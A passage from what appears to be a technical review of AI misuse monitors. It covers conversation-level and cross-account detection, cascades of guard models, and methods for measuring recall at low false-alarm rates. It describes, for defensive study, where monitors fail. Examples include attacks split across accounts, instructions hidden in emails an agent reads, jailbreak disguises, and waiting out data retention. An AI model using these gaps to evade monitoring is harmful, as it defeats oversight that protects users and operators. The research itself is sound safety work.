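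To test the effect of unrelated requests, the researchers inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with 50% probability. Recall fell by only one to five percentage points, and AUC changed by at most 0.012. Adding up the message scores would probably have reduced performance more, so the monitors seem able to ignore some of the irrelevant material. But the test may understate the drop in performance because the researchers lengthened only the harmful conversations, not the harmless ones used for comparison. The extra messages gave the monitors more chances to flag a harmful conversation without adding chances for a false alarm.

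Judging the intent of the whole conversation made detection much worse in another test, where instructions were hidden in material the agent read, such as an email. The harmless conversations contained the same instructions, but the agent did not follow them. The monitor that judged the whole conversation's intent had an AUC of 0.521, little better than guessing, because it reacted to the instructions whether or not the agent followed them. The single-message monitor reached 0.921. A monitor that read the whole conversation but judged only the agent's latest action reached 0.985.

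### Linking conversations and accounts

If someone divides a task among several accounts, even a monitor that reads whole conversations may have too little evidence. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a system that links related requests from different users. A language model first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups requests with similar meanings and adds up the highest scores in each group. If the total is high enough and several requests look suspicious, the system runs a second check on the related requests together to determine whether to refuse the latest one.

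A gated cascade stops checking a request whose own score is too low, but here the system can escalate that request if other accounts have sent suspicious ones.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 cyberattack tasks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests. With 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the system caught 65.8% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a standard monitor at the same rate. With ten times as many, the system caught between 81.1% and 87.2% at false positive rates between 2.35% and 3.09%, while the standard monitor caught 75.0% at 2.72%. The researchers report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Real attacks may be far rarer than one conversation in 100, so the gain on a real service could be smaller.

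The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of context, because the new system also checks some requests a second time and the standard monitor doesn't. With 50 tasks, the difference of 11 percentage points is only about five or six attacks. Better evidence that context mattered comes from a two-month exercise in which six people attacked the system. The system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose only for about the first 8,000 tokens.

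OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use when a later conversation raises a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm on difficult internal tests that spanned several conversations. These figures measure how the model responds and include no false positive rate, so they do not show how much better it detects risk. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary responses written with and without the notes.

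### The price of context

For a conversation of n messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads (n + 1)/2 times as much text as one that reads each message once. That is 8.5 times as much for 16 messages and about 50 times for 100. Storing the computations for earlier messages can avoid much of this repetition.

Monitoring can run without delaying users much. The Streaming Content Monitor checks each token while the model generates the next, so it lags by about one token. Its largest version took about as long per step as a generating model of the same size, so it still requires extra computation. The account-linking system adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests, because only the rest need the second check.

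Waiting for evidence also causes delay, because a monitor that needs sixteen messages to recognise a harmful goal may flag it only after the model has answered fifteen of them. But in 57% of harmful conversations in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor that judged overall intent raised its first flag before the agent had committed to anything harmful, often on the user message just before. Stopping an attack early is useful, but a monitor that reacts to preparatory steps may also stop people who take the same steps for legitimate reasons.

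Longer inputs can also dilute a score, as they did for Google's averaging probe. One remedy is to have one model pick out the suspicious passages and another judge only those. In the benchmark, this method had an AUC of 0.953 with Gemma 4 as the monitor, about the same as reading everything. With Qwen3.6, its AUC was 0.919, compared with 0.967 for reading everything, perhaps because the first step left out evidence that the second needed.

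A monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm in a long conversation. Suppose harmless messages have an average score of zero and the monitor flags a conversation when its total score exceeds a fixed limit. A limit that flags 1% of harmless conversations with 16 independent messages would flag about 12% of those with 64, because the totals of longer conversations vary more. The limit therefore has to rise with length to keep the false alarm rate constant.

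Checking the total after every message creates more chances for a false alarm. On the bell-curve model, this at most doubles the FPR for a conversation of fixed length. In the sixteen-message example, a developer could therefore keep the overall FPR within 1% by choosing a limit that gives a 0.5% FPR when the total is checked only at the end. This would still catch at least 28% of harmful conversations. More elaborate statistics may not be necessary. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found that a simple calibrated threshold was competitive with monitors based on sequential hypothesis testing, which is designed for evidence that arrives over time.

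Using context also reduces users' privacy somewhat. The account-linking system keeps suspicious requests and shows related ones from different accounts to a language model, so the model may examine a harmless user's work because it resembles an attacker's. OpenAI limits its notes to serious safety concerns and keeps them only for a limited time. A shorter period protects privacy better but makes it easier for an attacker to wait until the earlier evidence is deleted.

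## Published results in which another layer added little or nothing

Many added layers only check the same text again, whereas some monitors examine the whole conversation. In several published tests, layers that rechecked the same text improved detection very little.

### A cascade that missed more than its second stage

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, describes a small language model for cybersecurity work that can classify a request in two ways. A fast classifier computes a probability from the model's activations in about 8 milliseconds, or the model acts as a judge and generates a verdict of up to eight tokens. The paper combines the two with a deferral band, sending requests that the classifier scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to the judge.

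The test used WildJailbreak, a public collection with 2,000 harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks and 210 harmless ones in a similar style. The fast classifier had an AUC of 0.966. Mayoral-Vilches first compared the cascade's results on the full set with the judge's results on a smaller set of 300 harmful requests and the 210 harmless ones. He later ran the judge on the full set and reran all three detectors on the smaller one.

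| Detector | Recall, 2,000 harmful | Recall, 300 harmful | False alarms of 210, full run | False alarms of 210, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 88.0% | 14 | 13 |
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | – | 34 | – |
| Judge alone | 96.6% | 96.3% | 30 | 30 |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 93.0% | 31 | 32 |

The runs agree well. The cascade escalated more of the full set (about 34%) than of the smaller one (25%) because the full set has a larger share of harmful requests. Nearly everything it escalated was harmful, since the fast classifier gave at most 14 harmless requests a score of 0.3 or more.

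The results at a threshold of 0.2 help explain why the cascade did worse than its judge. Outside the band, the cascade flags every request that scores at least 0.2, including those between 0.2 and 0.3, without sending it to the judge. The requests it does send would all have been flagged at a threshold of 0.2. The judge can therefore remove flags but not add any, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed 95.5%.

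With a threshold of 0.2, the fast classifier alone flags 1,910 harmful and 34 harmless requests. The cascade flagged 1,888 harmful and 31 harmless requests. If the scores were the same across runs, about 750 calls to the judge cleared 22 harmful requests and only 3 harmless ones.

Most of the requests the cascade got wrong never reached the judge. Of the 112 harmful requests the cascade missed, 90 had scored below 0.2. The judge alone missed 69 of the 2,000 in total, including the 22 it cleared in the band, so it would have caught at least 43 of those 90. About 20 harmless requests, roughly two thirds of the cascade's false alarms, scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Extending the band down to 0.2 would have sent about 150 more requests to the judge, which might have cleared some of these false alarms, but the wider band would still have missed the harmful requests that scored below 0.2.

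A developer could probably have matched the cascade by setting the fast classifier's threshold a little above 0.2 and never calling the judge. Interpolating linearly between the fast classifier's two results in the full run gives a recall of about 94.5% at the cascade's FPR of 14.8%, compared with the cascade's 94.4%.

Mayoral-Vilches concludes from the rerun that the cascade is "worse on both axes" than the judge. The conclusion is well supported for recall, where the judge caught 43 more of the 2,000 harmful requests. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a difference that large, even if the two detectors missed entirely different requests.

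The judge and the cascade differ by only two false alarms in the rerun and one in the full run. Both runs used the same 210 harmless requests, so each request changes the FPR by about half a percentage point, and the full run doesn't make the comparison more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 14.3% FPR runs from about 10% to 20%. Comparing the detectors request by request is more precise, but the usual significance test would still detect a difference only if at least six requests favoured the judge and none favoured the cascade, which is a gap of almost three percentage points.

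The cascade did avoid two thirds of the judge calls on the full set and three quarters on the smaller one. It would avoid more in ordinary use, since at most 7% of the harmless requests fell in the band even though they resembled jailbreaks. But the judge outputs only a few tokens, so each avoided call saves less than it would with a judge that explains its reasoning.

Some other cascades in the paper beat both of their parts. In reviewing code for vulnerabilities, the fast method had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless items passed) of 84.1%, the judge 88.8%, and the cascade 90.2%. The two parts were about equally good and made different mistakes. In detecting whether the model had refused a request, however, the fast classifier was right 96.5% of the time, the judge 76.7%, and the cascade 82.3%. The cascade did worse than the fast classifier because it sent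 the difficult cases to the less accurate judge. Some of Anthropic's cascades also did worse than their first stage, but because the first threshold was too high.

### Too few attacks left to catch

Leong also tested how much a second and third extra classifier add, using the same 49 prompts that had fooled the target classifier. Each extra classifier, which Leong calls a canary, raises an alarm if the gap between its score and the target's is larger than on 95% of clean inputs. The system raises an alarm if any canary does.

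The best single canary, a small classifier called Text-Moderation, caught 46 of the 49. Adding Llama Guard raised the count to 48, and adding ShieldGemma as a third canary didn't change it.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma added little because Text-Moderation had missed only three of the 49 prompts. This doesn't mean that the canaries made the same mistakes. Llama Guard by itself caught about three quarters of the 49, so if its misses were independent of Text-Moderation's, it should have caught about two of those three, and it caught two. ShieldGemma could then have added at most one, so the test provides very little evidence about whether a third classifier would help against attacks that the first two often miss.

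Even the two extra detections may overstate the benefit. Each canary raises an alarm on about 5% of clean inputs, and Leong did not tighten the thresholds when adding more canaries. Because an alarm from any one canary flags the input, the false positive rate could be as high as 10% for the pair and 15% for the trio. Leong therefore describes the gains as an upper bound. Stricter thresholds that kept the pair's rate at 5% might have eliminated both extra detections.

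Mayoral-Vilches reports a more extreme example. He gave an open model, Qwen3.5-4B, 165 tasks in which the material it had to read contained hidden instructions from an attacker. The study counted additional tool requests as a sign that an attack might be working. The model made none and completed every task. Putting the fast classifier in front of the model as a guard could not reduce that count, and the guard blocked 21 of the inputs, so the model completed only 144 tasks.

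### Layers that largely repeat an existing verdict

The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) gives each response a safe or unsafe verdict and separately predicts which categories of harm it contains. A controlled test in the paper compared using the verdict alone with a rule that also flags a response if the model predicts any category of harm.

| Test set | Macro F1, safety verdict alone | Macro F1, either output flags |
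|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88.9 | 91.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| BeaverTails | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| XSTest | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| Average | 82.7 | 82.7 |

The second output caught some harmful responses in HarmBench that the first had passed. On the other three sets, the extra false alarms outweighed any gains. XSTest, for example, contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which the category output sometimes flagged because of their wording. The comparison also didn't hold the false positive rate fixed, so the gain on HarmBench may partly come from flagging more responses.

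Both outputs come from the same network reading the same response, so they may share many errors. Two separately trained guards might have combined better. *GLiGuard* still uses the combined rule by default because it is consistent with the rule for prompts and improved results on HarmBench without lowering the average.

A new detector can also repeat what the guarded model already does. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines monitors that look for harm in a model's activations. One of them, Latent Guard, is trained on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. Harm and refusal always occur together in this data, so the monitor may learn to predict refusal. It would then mostly flag requests the model would refuse anyway.

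Adding harmful requests that the model had answered should separate harmfulness from refusal, but well-trained models answer very few of the requests in the standard test sets, so refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples for 14 of the 15 models. As its title states, the paper found overall that such monitors work no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false alarm rate.

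*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that research on combining safeguards for language models has generally not measured whether their errors differ. The paper also cites older work showing that measures of diversity predict a combination's accuracy only imperfectly. A developer who finds that two safeguards often disagree therefore still needs to test whether combining them detects more harmful content.

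### When a general model beat the specialised guards

Sometimes the first detector is so weak that replacing it makes more sense than adding another. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) argued for this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, using a benchmark called BELLS. They compared five specialised guards with six general language models, which they simply told to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not.

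The benchmark has 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, the last spread evenly over 11 categories of harm. The researchers also turned prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreaks, for example by encoding the text or wrapping it in a story. A system's overall score gives half of the weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts and a quarter each to recall on direct requests and on jailbreaks:

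score = ¼ × recall on direct requests + ¼ × recall on jailbreaks + ½ × (1 − FPR)

The two recall columns in the paper's main results seem to be swapped. For example, Lakera Guard's recall averages 66.5% across the direct-request categories, but the main results list that figure under jailbreaks. The table below corrects this.

| System | Recall, direct requests | Recall, jailbreaks | FPR | Score |
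|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models outscored all five guards. The best guard, NeMo, is a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that a detector's general ability matters more than specialised training or handwritten rules.

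Some of the gap arises because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks, not harmful questions asked directly. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real service has to handle both. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built for content moderation, is a fairer comparison. Its recall on direct requests averaged about 63% over the 11 categories, compared with 85% for GPT-4. But the main comparison doesn't include a false positive rate for Llama Guard 4, so some of that difference could come from a stricter threshold. GPT-4 also supplied the initial labels, which may have helped it slightly even though people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones.

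### Newer guard models

The BELLS tests date from early 2025, and the results for specialised guards have since changed a good deal. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems, again including both specialised guards and general models, and also measured speed and cost. The specialised Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of direct harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones. The results for harmful responses were similarly close.

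These tests leave out borderline content, so they are easier than real traffic. Even with zero false alarms on 300 requests, the true FPR could also be about 1%, the same as the screen's in the million-exchange example.

General models still did better on jailbreaks. Half of the specialised detectors flagged more than 50% of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the median for general models was 14.2%. Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of these harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues suggest that such detectors react to unusual form rather than harmful intent. The general result of 2025 therefore still holds for jailbreaks but no longer for direct requests.

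### Replacing the base or adding to it

If LLM Guard were the screen in a gated cascade, the whole system would catch at most 0.2% of the direct harmful requests in BELLS, so the obvious choice would be to replace it. Running it alongside GPT-4 and flagging anything either one detects would raise the detection rate on those requests by at most 0.2 percentage points over GPT-4 alone, though it might catch some additional jailbreaks.

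The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate of how much a weak detector adds to a strong one. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts, which corresponds to a separation of about 2.3. Lakera Guard's rates correspond to a separation of only 0.8. If the two detectors' errors were independent and the system combined their scores ideally, adding Lakera Guard would raise recall from 90.5% to about 92% at the same false-positive rate. If their scores had a correlation of about 0.33, it would add nothing. If cost didn't matter, GPT-5.2 alone would therefore be nearly as good as both together.

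The main arguments against using a general model to check responses are cost and delay. GPT-5.2 took about 1.12 seconds per response and cost $950 per million, while Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds and cost $86 per million, or about $11 when it processed responses in batches. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that general models have become relatively cheap, and that better detection often justifies the expense in critical uses.

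That reply is convincing only if the general model detects more. On clearly harmful responses, Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% and GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%, and neither flagged any of the harmless ones. Replacing Qwen3Guard with GPT-5.2 would multiply the cost with no measurable benefit on this test. Having GPT-5.2 review only the 5% of responses that looked most suspicious would cost about $134 per million without batching, but it could not raise recall. It could still help clear false alarms on borderline content, which the test doesn't include.

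For jailbreaks, a cheap screen followed by a general model makes more sense, because the second stage can clear many of the screen's false alarms. With Lakera Guard as the screen and GPT-5.2 as the gate, recall would be between 85.8% and 90.5%. The screen would escalate most harmless prompts that are written like jailbreaks, but this would cost little if few users write such prompts. The cascade could therefore save money.

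A larger or more expensive replacement isn't always better. Waibl and colleagues found that newer or larger models in the same family mostly raised fewer false alarms on jailbreak-style prompts but rarely caught more attacks. In Mayoral-Vilches's tests, an 800-billion-parameter judge caught 87.7% of the harmful requests in the smaller set and flagged 16.2% of the harmless ones. It caught a smaller share of harmful requests than the four-billion-parameter judge and had no lower a false alarm rate.

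Research on guards that write out their reasoning is mixed. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that a two-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a label averaged 77.31 on tests of detecting harmful responses, compared with 76.56 for a three-billion-parameter reasoning guard. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning did help, especially on harder tests. The second study is better evidence about the effect of reasoning because it kept the underlying model and training data the same. The first shows that a well-trained guard can match a reasoning guard without the extra computation.

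Developers may also be able to improve the base classifier they already have. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested guard models on descriptions of cases that might break a rule. Presenting each description as a model's response instead of a user's prompt raised WildGuard's average AUC by 0.32, without retraining or a new classifier.

Retraining a guard only to reduce false alarms can make it miss more harmful content. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe and retraining the guard halved its false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points. The guard had started to treat whole topics as safe. The developers then paired each safe response with an unsafe one that answered the same prompt in similar words and at similar length, so that the guard had to learn whether a response gave real help with something harmful.

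## How to evaluate a layered moderation system

HaloGuard's first retraining lowered both its false positive rate (FPR) and its recall, and those two changes alone don't show whether it got better or worse at separating harmful from harmless responses. Adding a layer usually changes both too, so an evaluation has to compare the systems' recall at the same FPR, and at an FPR the service could accept.

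### Recall at a low false positive rate

The AUC is the average recall over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, so the range below 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 to it. But a large service may only be able to use FPRs in that range, since even 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges.

The bell-curve model shows how much the AUC can hide. A separation of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92. To flag only 0.1% of harmless items, the threshold has to be 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless mean, which is 1.09 above the harmful mean:

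recall at 0.1% FPR = Φ(2 − 3.09) = Φ(−1.09) ≈ 14%

Recall at a fixed FPR is the recall at the loosest threshold that keeps false alarms within a chosen limit. On a finite test set, the FPR moves in steps because each harmless item either crosses the threshold or doesn't. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which tests detectors for industrial plants, reports recall at the last step inside the limit instead of interpolating between steps. It also fixed the limit before any results were seen, so the limit could not be chosen to suit the detector.

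In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) argued early for using this measure in chatbot moderation. Their detector, MULI, uses the scores a language model gives to each possible first token of its answer. A model that is about to comply with a toxic prompt often still gives a fairly high score to words such as "Sorry", so a simple classifier trained on these scores can detect the prompt with almost no extra computation. The table shows recall on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot prompts, with the bell-curve example for comparison.

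| Detector | 10% FPR | 1% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve model, separation 2 | 76% | 37% | 14% | 4% |
| Llama Guard | 90.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 86.2% | 39.0% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| MULI | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% | 24.0% |

At a 10% false positive rate, Llama Guard and MULI look similar, but at 0.1% MULI catches eight times as many toxic prompts. The difference is also hard to see from accuracy, which was 95.5% for Llama Guard and 97.7% for MULI. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 92.9%, because most of the prompts were harmless.

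The bell-curve model would not have predicted Llama Guard's drop in recall, because a detector with bell-curve scores and Llama Guard's recall at a 10% false positive rate (FPR) would still catch about 32% of harmful content at a 0.1% FPR. Developers therefore have to measure recall at the FPR they plan to use.

Recall at a single low FPR can be noisy, because it depends on a handful of high-scoring harmless items. The AUC variant that Cunningham and colleagues used in 2025, log-space AUROC, reduces this noise by averaging recall over a range of low FPRs, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale:

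log-space AUROC = 1/ln(b/a) × ∫ₐᵇ recall(f)/f df, with a = 0.1% and b = 10%

The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. On this measure, the detector with a separation of 2 scores about 0.40, and guessing scores about 0.02 instead of the usual 0.5.

Ordinary AUC and log-space AUROC can give very different impressions of the same improvement. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that gives a high score only when several stretches of text are suspicious. On conversations about biology, the ordinary AUC rose from 97.40% to 98.21%, which looks negligible, but recall at a 1% FPR improved by 35.55% and log-space AUROC by 16.80%.

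A detector can have a high AUC and still catch nothing at a given threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will follow instructions planted in material it reads. The probe had an AUC of 0.922, but with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the planted instructions.

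Part of the explanation is how false alarms were counted. Gao computed the AUC over single attempts, but each task had ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole task. If attempts were independent, a 5% FPR per attempt would become 40% per task, so the threshold had to be much stricter than one that gives 5% per attempt. A chatbot developer must likewise decide whether to count false alarms per message or per conversation before comparing systems.

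### Score every item with every stage

The developer should run every stage on every test item, including the items that the screen would drop in use. The developer can then put all the scores in one table and work out what any gate, deferral band or score ensemble would have done, at any thresholds, without running the classifiers again. If the second stage scores only escalated items, the test can't show how many of the dropped items that stage would have caught.

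The table should also mark missing scores, since Leong found that reasoning models can return an empty reply that the scoring code gives a default score.

These scores also show how many harmful items both stages miss. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful items, of which the screen misses 200 and the second stage misses 150. If their errors were independent, they would share about 30 misses, but suppose they share 90. The second stage would catch the other 110 items that the screen missed, so escalating more traffic could recover up to that many. The 90 shared misses would remain even if the screen escalated everything. Averaging the two stages' scores might recover a few that fell just short of both thresholds, but most would need a better detector or more information.

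The same count for harmless items shows how many false alarms the stages share.

### Remove each layer in turn

Layer ablation means removing one layer and testing what remains. For a system that averages the scores of a probe and a language model on escalated exchanges, a developer would want to test at least the probe alone, the language model alone, a plain gate that doesn't use the probe's score after escalation, and the full system. Each version needs new thresholds that give it the same system false positive rate.

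Skipping that last step can reverse the result. In the earlier bell-curve example, the cascade that escalated 20% of harmless items had 58% recall at a 0.1% FPR. If the developer removes the screen and leaves the second stage's threshold unchanged, recall rises to 66%, which makes the screen look harmful, but the FPR also rises to 0.5%. With the threshold reset for a 0.1% FPR, the second stage alone has 46% recall, so the screen was adding 12 percentage points. The screen alone has 14% recall at that FPR.

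When a system has three or more layers, removing one at a time isn't enough to show what each contributes, because two layers may catch the same harmful content. Detection would then drop only when both are removed.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, found that the effects of different parts of a prompt can interact. They had a language model review 91 warnings from a web-security scanner, 21 of them false. With the full five-part prompt, the model cleared 10 of the false warnings. Removing any one of three particular parts raised this to 11, which made each part look slightly unhelpful, but removing all three lowered it to 7. These numbers are small, and the versions also differed in how many real warnings they kept, so some of the change is a shift in strictness. Still, adding up the effects of the single removals would have predicted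 a rise to 13 instead of a drop.

### Separate data and paired comparisons

Evaluators should set thresholds and weights on different data than they use for the final results. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) instead trains and tests small classifiers on different parts of the same test sets, and it describes the results as an upper bound on how separable the cases are, not as the performance of a deployed monitor.

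Trying many settings can weaken a statistical guarantee, even on separate data. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, looked for thresholds that could silence false heart alarms with a statistical guarantee about how many of the silenced alarms were real. They found that a finer search could guarantee less, because the correction for multiple attempts grows with every candidate threshold.

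A threshold chosen in advance rarely gives the intended FPR on new data. Gao's thresholds were set for a 10% FPR but produced FPRs between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set. A developer should report recall and FPR at the chosen thresholds, because those are the rates users would experience. If the versions have different FPRs, the developer can also compare them after adjusting each threshold so that the FPRs match on the test data. This second comparison shows which version better separates harmful from harmless items, but not how well its threshold could have been set in advance.

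The same adjustment works when one of the systems has no threshold. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors with the models' own refusals. A model either refuses or answers, so they set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted how many harmful prompts the monitor and the model each caught.

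Confidence intervals should account for all versions having judged the same items. Suppose the system catches 800 of 1,000 harmful items without a layer and 830 with it. If we treat these as results from two unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the gain is about −0.4 to 6.4 percentage points. But if adding the layer caught 40 items that were previously missed and missed 10 that were previously caught, the paired interval is only about 1.6 to 4.4 points, because the results for the other 950 items didn't change.

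When the thresholds also depend on the sample, a bootstrap can include that uncertainty. The developer draws items from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, keeping all the scores for each item together. The developer resets each version's threshold to meet the target FPR and records the difference in recall. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Mishra and colleagues refitted their thresholds in this way. If the test set has several rewrites of one prompt, the developer should draw them as a group and keep them together when splitting the data for training and testing.

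A paired comparison can still be inconclusive. Sun and colleagues compared two prompts on the scanner's 91 warnings. The new prompt corrected 13 of the old prompt's errors but made 7 new ones. If the two prompts were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 26% of the time. They estimate that detecting a ten-point improvement in clearing false warnings would take about 200 false warnings, and they had 21.

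### How many harmless items a test needs

If a detector's true FPR is f, the chance that it raises no false alarm on n independent harmless items is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A detector that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items could still have an FPR of about 0.1%.

| Harmless items, with no false alarm | FPR that the result still allows |
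|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The same arithmetic limits how strict a threshold the data can support. In one experiment, Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks for setting thresholds. Even a 10% limit on the false positive rate needs 29, so the method set no threshold instead of reporting a rate of zero.

The right-hand column of the ToxicChat table has a similar weakness. The test set had 4,721 harmless prompts, so a false positive rate (FPR) limit of 0.01% allows no false alarms. Any of those thresholds could have a true FPR of about 0.06%, six times the limit.

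Measuring a false positive rate precisely takes many more harmless exchanges than ruling out a high one. If the rate is 0.1%, a test with 100,000 harmless exchanges would produce about 100 false alarms, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. Ordinary traffic can supply these exchanges without much labelling, because so little of it is harmful.

### Harm that nobody checks

Recall is harder to measure in a deployed system because people usually review only what it flags, which leads to an error called verification bias. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The screen escalates 55,000, including 70 of the harmful ones, and the second stage catches 63 of those. Reviewers who check every escalated exchange will find 70 harmful ones and calculate a recall of 63/70, or 90%. The true recall is 63%, because the screen dropped 30 harmful exchanges that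 nobody reviewed.

Reviewers who check only the final flags can't tell how many harmful cases the system missed. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) used 4,054 alarms from two monitors, of which 638 were false. That gives a precision of 84%, but recall can't be calculated from alarms alone.

Checking a random sample of the 945,000 dropped exchanges would usually reveal little about recall, because only 30 of them are harmful. A check of 10,000 would find 0.3 on average, and about 73% of such checks would find none. If a check found none, then by the rule of three there could still be about 280 harmful exchanges among those dropped, which would put recall at about 18%.

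Sampling by score finds more misses for the same work. The developer gives each dropped exchange i a probability pᵢ of a check, which is higher for more suspicious exchanges but never zero. Reviewers then record yᵢ = 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Each harmful exchange they find counts 1/pᵢ times:

estimated misses = Σ yᵢ/pᵢ, over all the checked exchanges

A harmful exchange with a 1 in 50 chance of a check therefore stands for 50. On average each one contributes pᵢ × 1/pᵢ = 1, so the estimate is correct on average however poor the scores are. In this example the reviewers already know about the seven harmful exchanges that the second stage cleared, so:

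estimated recall = 63/(63 + 7 + estimated misses)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a version of this for social media. It samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a classifier's score, with a minimum that gives every post some chance of being selected. Views matter there because the goal is to measure how much violating content people see, whereas an exchange with a chatbot typically has one reader.

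The scores should come from a detector other than the screen, because the screen gave everything it dropped a low score. Suppose the developer runs the second stage once over all the dropped exchanges, and 25 of the 30 misses are among the 10,000 with the highest scores. Reviewers check 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the remaining 935,000. They will find about 12 or 13 misses in the high-scoring group, each counted as two because they checked half the group, and probably none in the rest. The estimated total will usually be near 25 misses, which gives an estimated recall of about 66%.

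About one time in 37, the reviewers will also find a miss in the low-scoring group, which counts as 187 misses and badly distorts the estimate. If they find none there, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 560 harmful exchanges in that group, which is higher than the random check's limit for all exchanges. Sampling by score is good at finding misses that another detector can recognise, but it would take many more reviews to rule out a large number of misses that every detector scores as harmless.

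Modelling the scores does not avoid this problem when harm is very rare. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) uses a small labelled subset to estimate how the probability of a violation changes with a classifier's score, then applies that curve to all the content to estimate prevalence and an upper bound. For very rare harm, the result depends on the lowest part of the curve. An error of 1 in 10,000 in the estimated probability there, applied to 935,000 exchanges, would add or remove about 94 harmful exchanges from the estimate.

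### What different tests measure and miss

A static test set, a fixed collection of labelled items, is the best tool for ablation because every version can be run on the same items, but it measures recall only on the kinds of harm it contains. All the activation monitors that Mishra and colleagues tested had AUCs of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts from familiar sources. The AUC of the published version of one of them, Latent Guard, fell to 0.62 on reworded prompts, below that of a classifier based on word counts.

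Recall also depends on how obvious the harmful items are. At a 0.1% false positive rate, OpenAI's moderation service caught 6% of toxic prompts in ToxicChat but 64% in another collection of chatbot conversations. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the second collection having far fewer ambiguous prompts.

Hard negatives show which harmless content a detector confuses with harmful content. He, Sel and colleagues tested their probe for chemical weapons on one set of harmful examples and several sets of harmless ones. Log-space AUROC was 99.87% against exam questions, 87.63% against ordinary chatbot conversations on other subjects, and 68.00% against ordinary conversations about chemistry. The figure for a real service would depend on how much of its traffic resembles each set.

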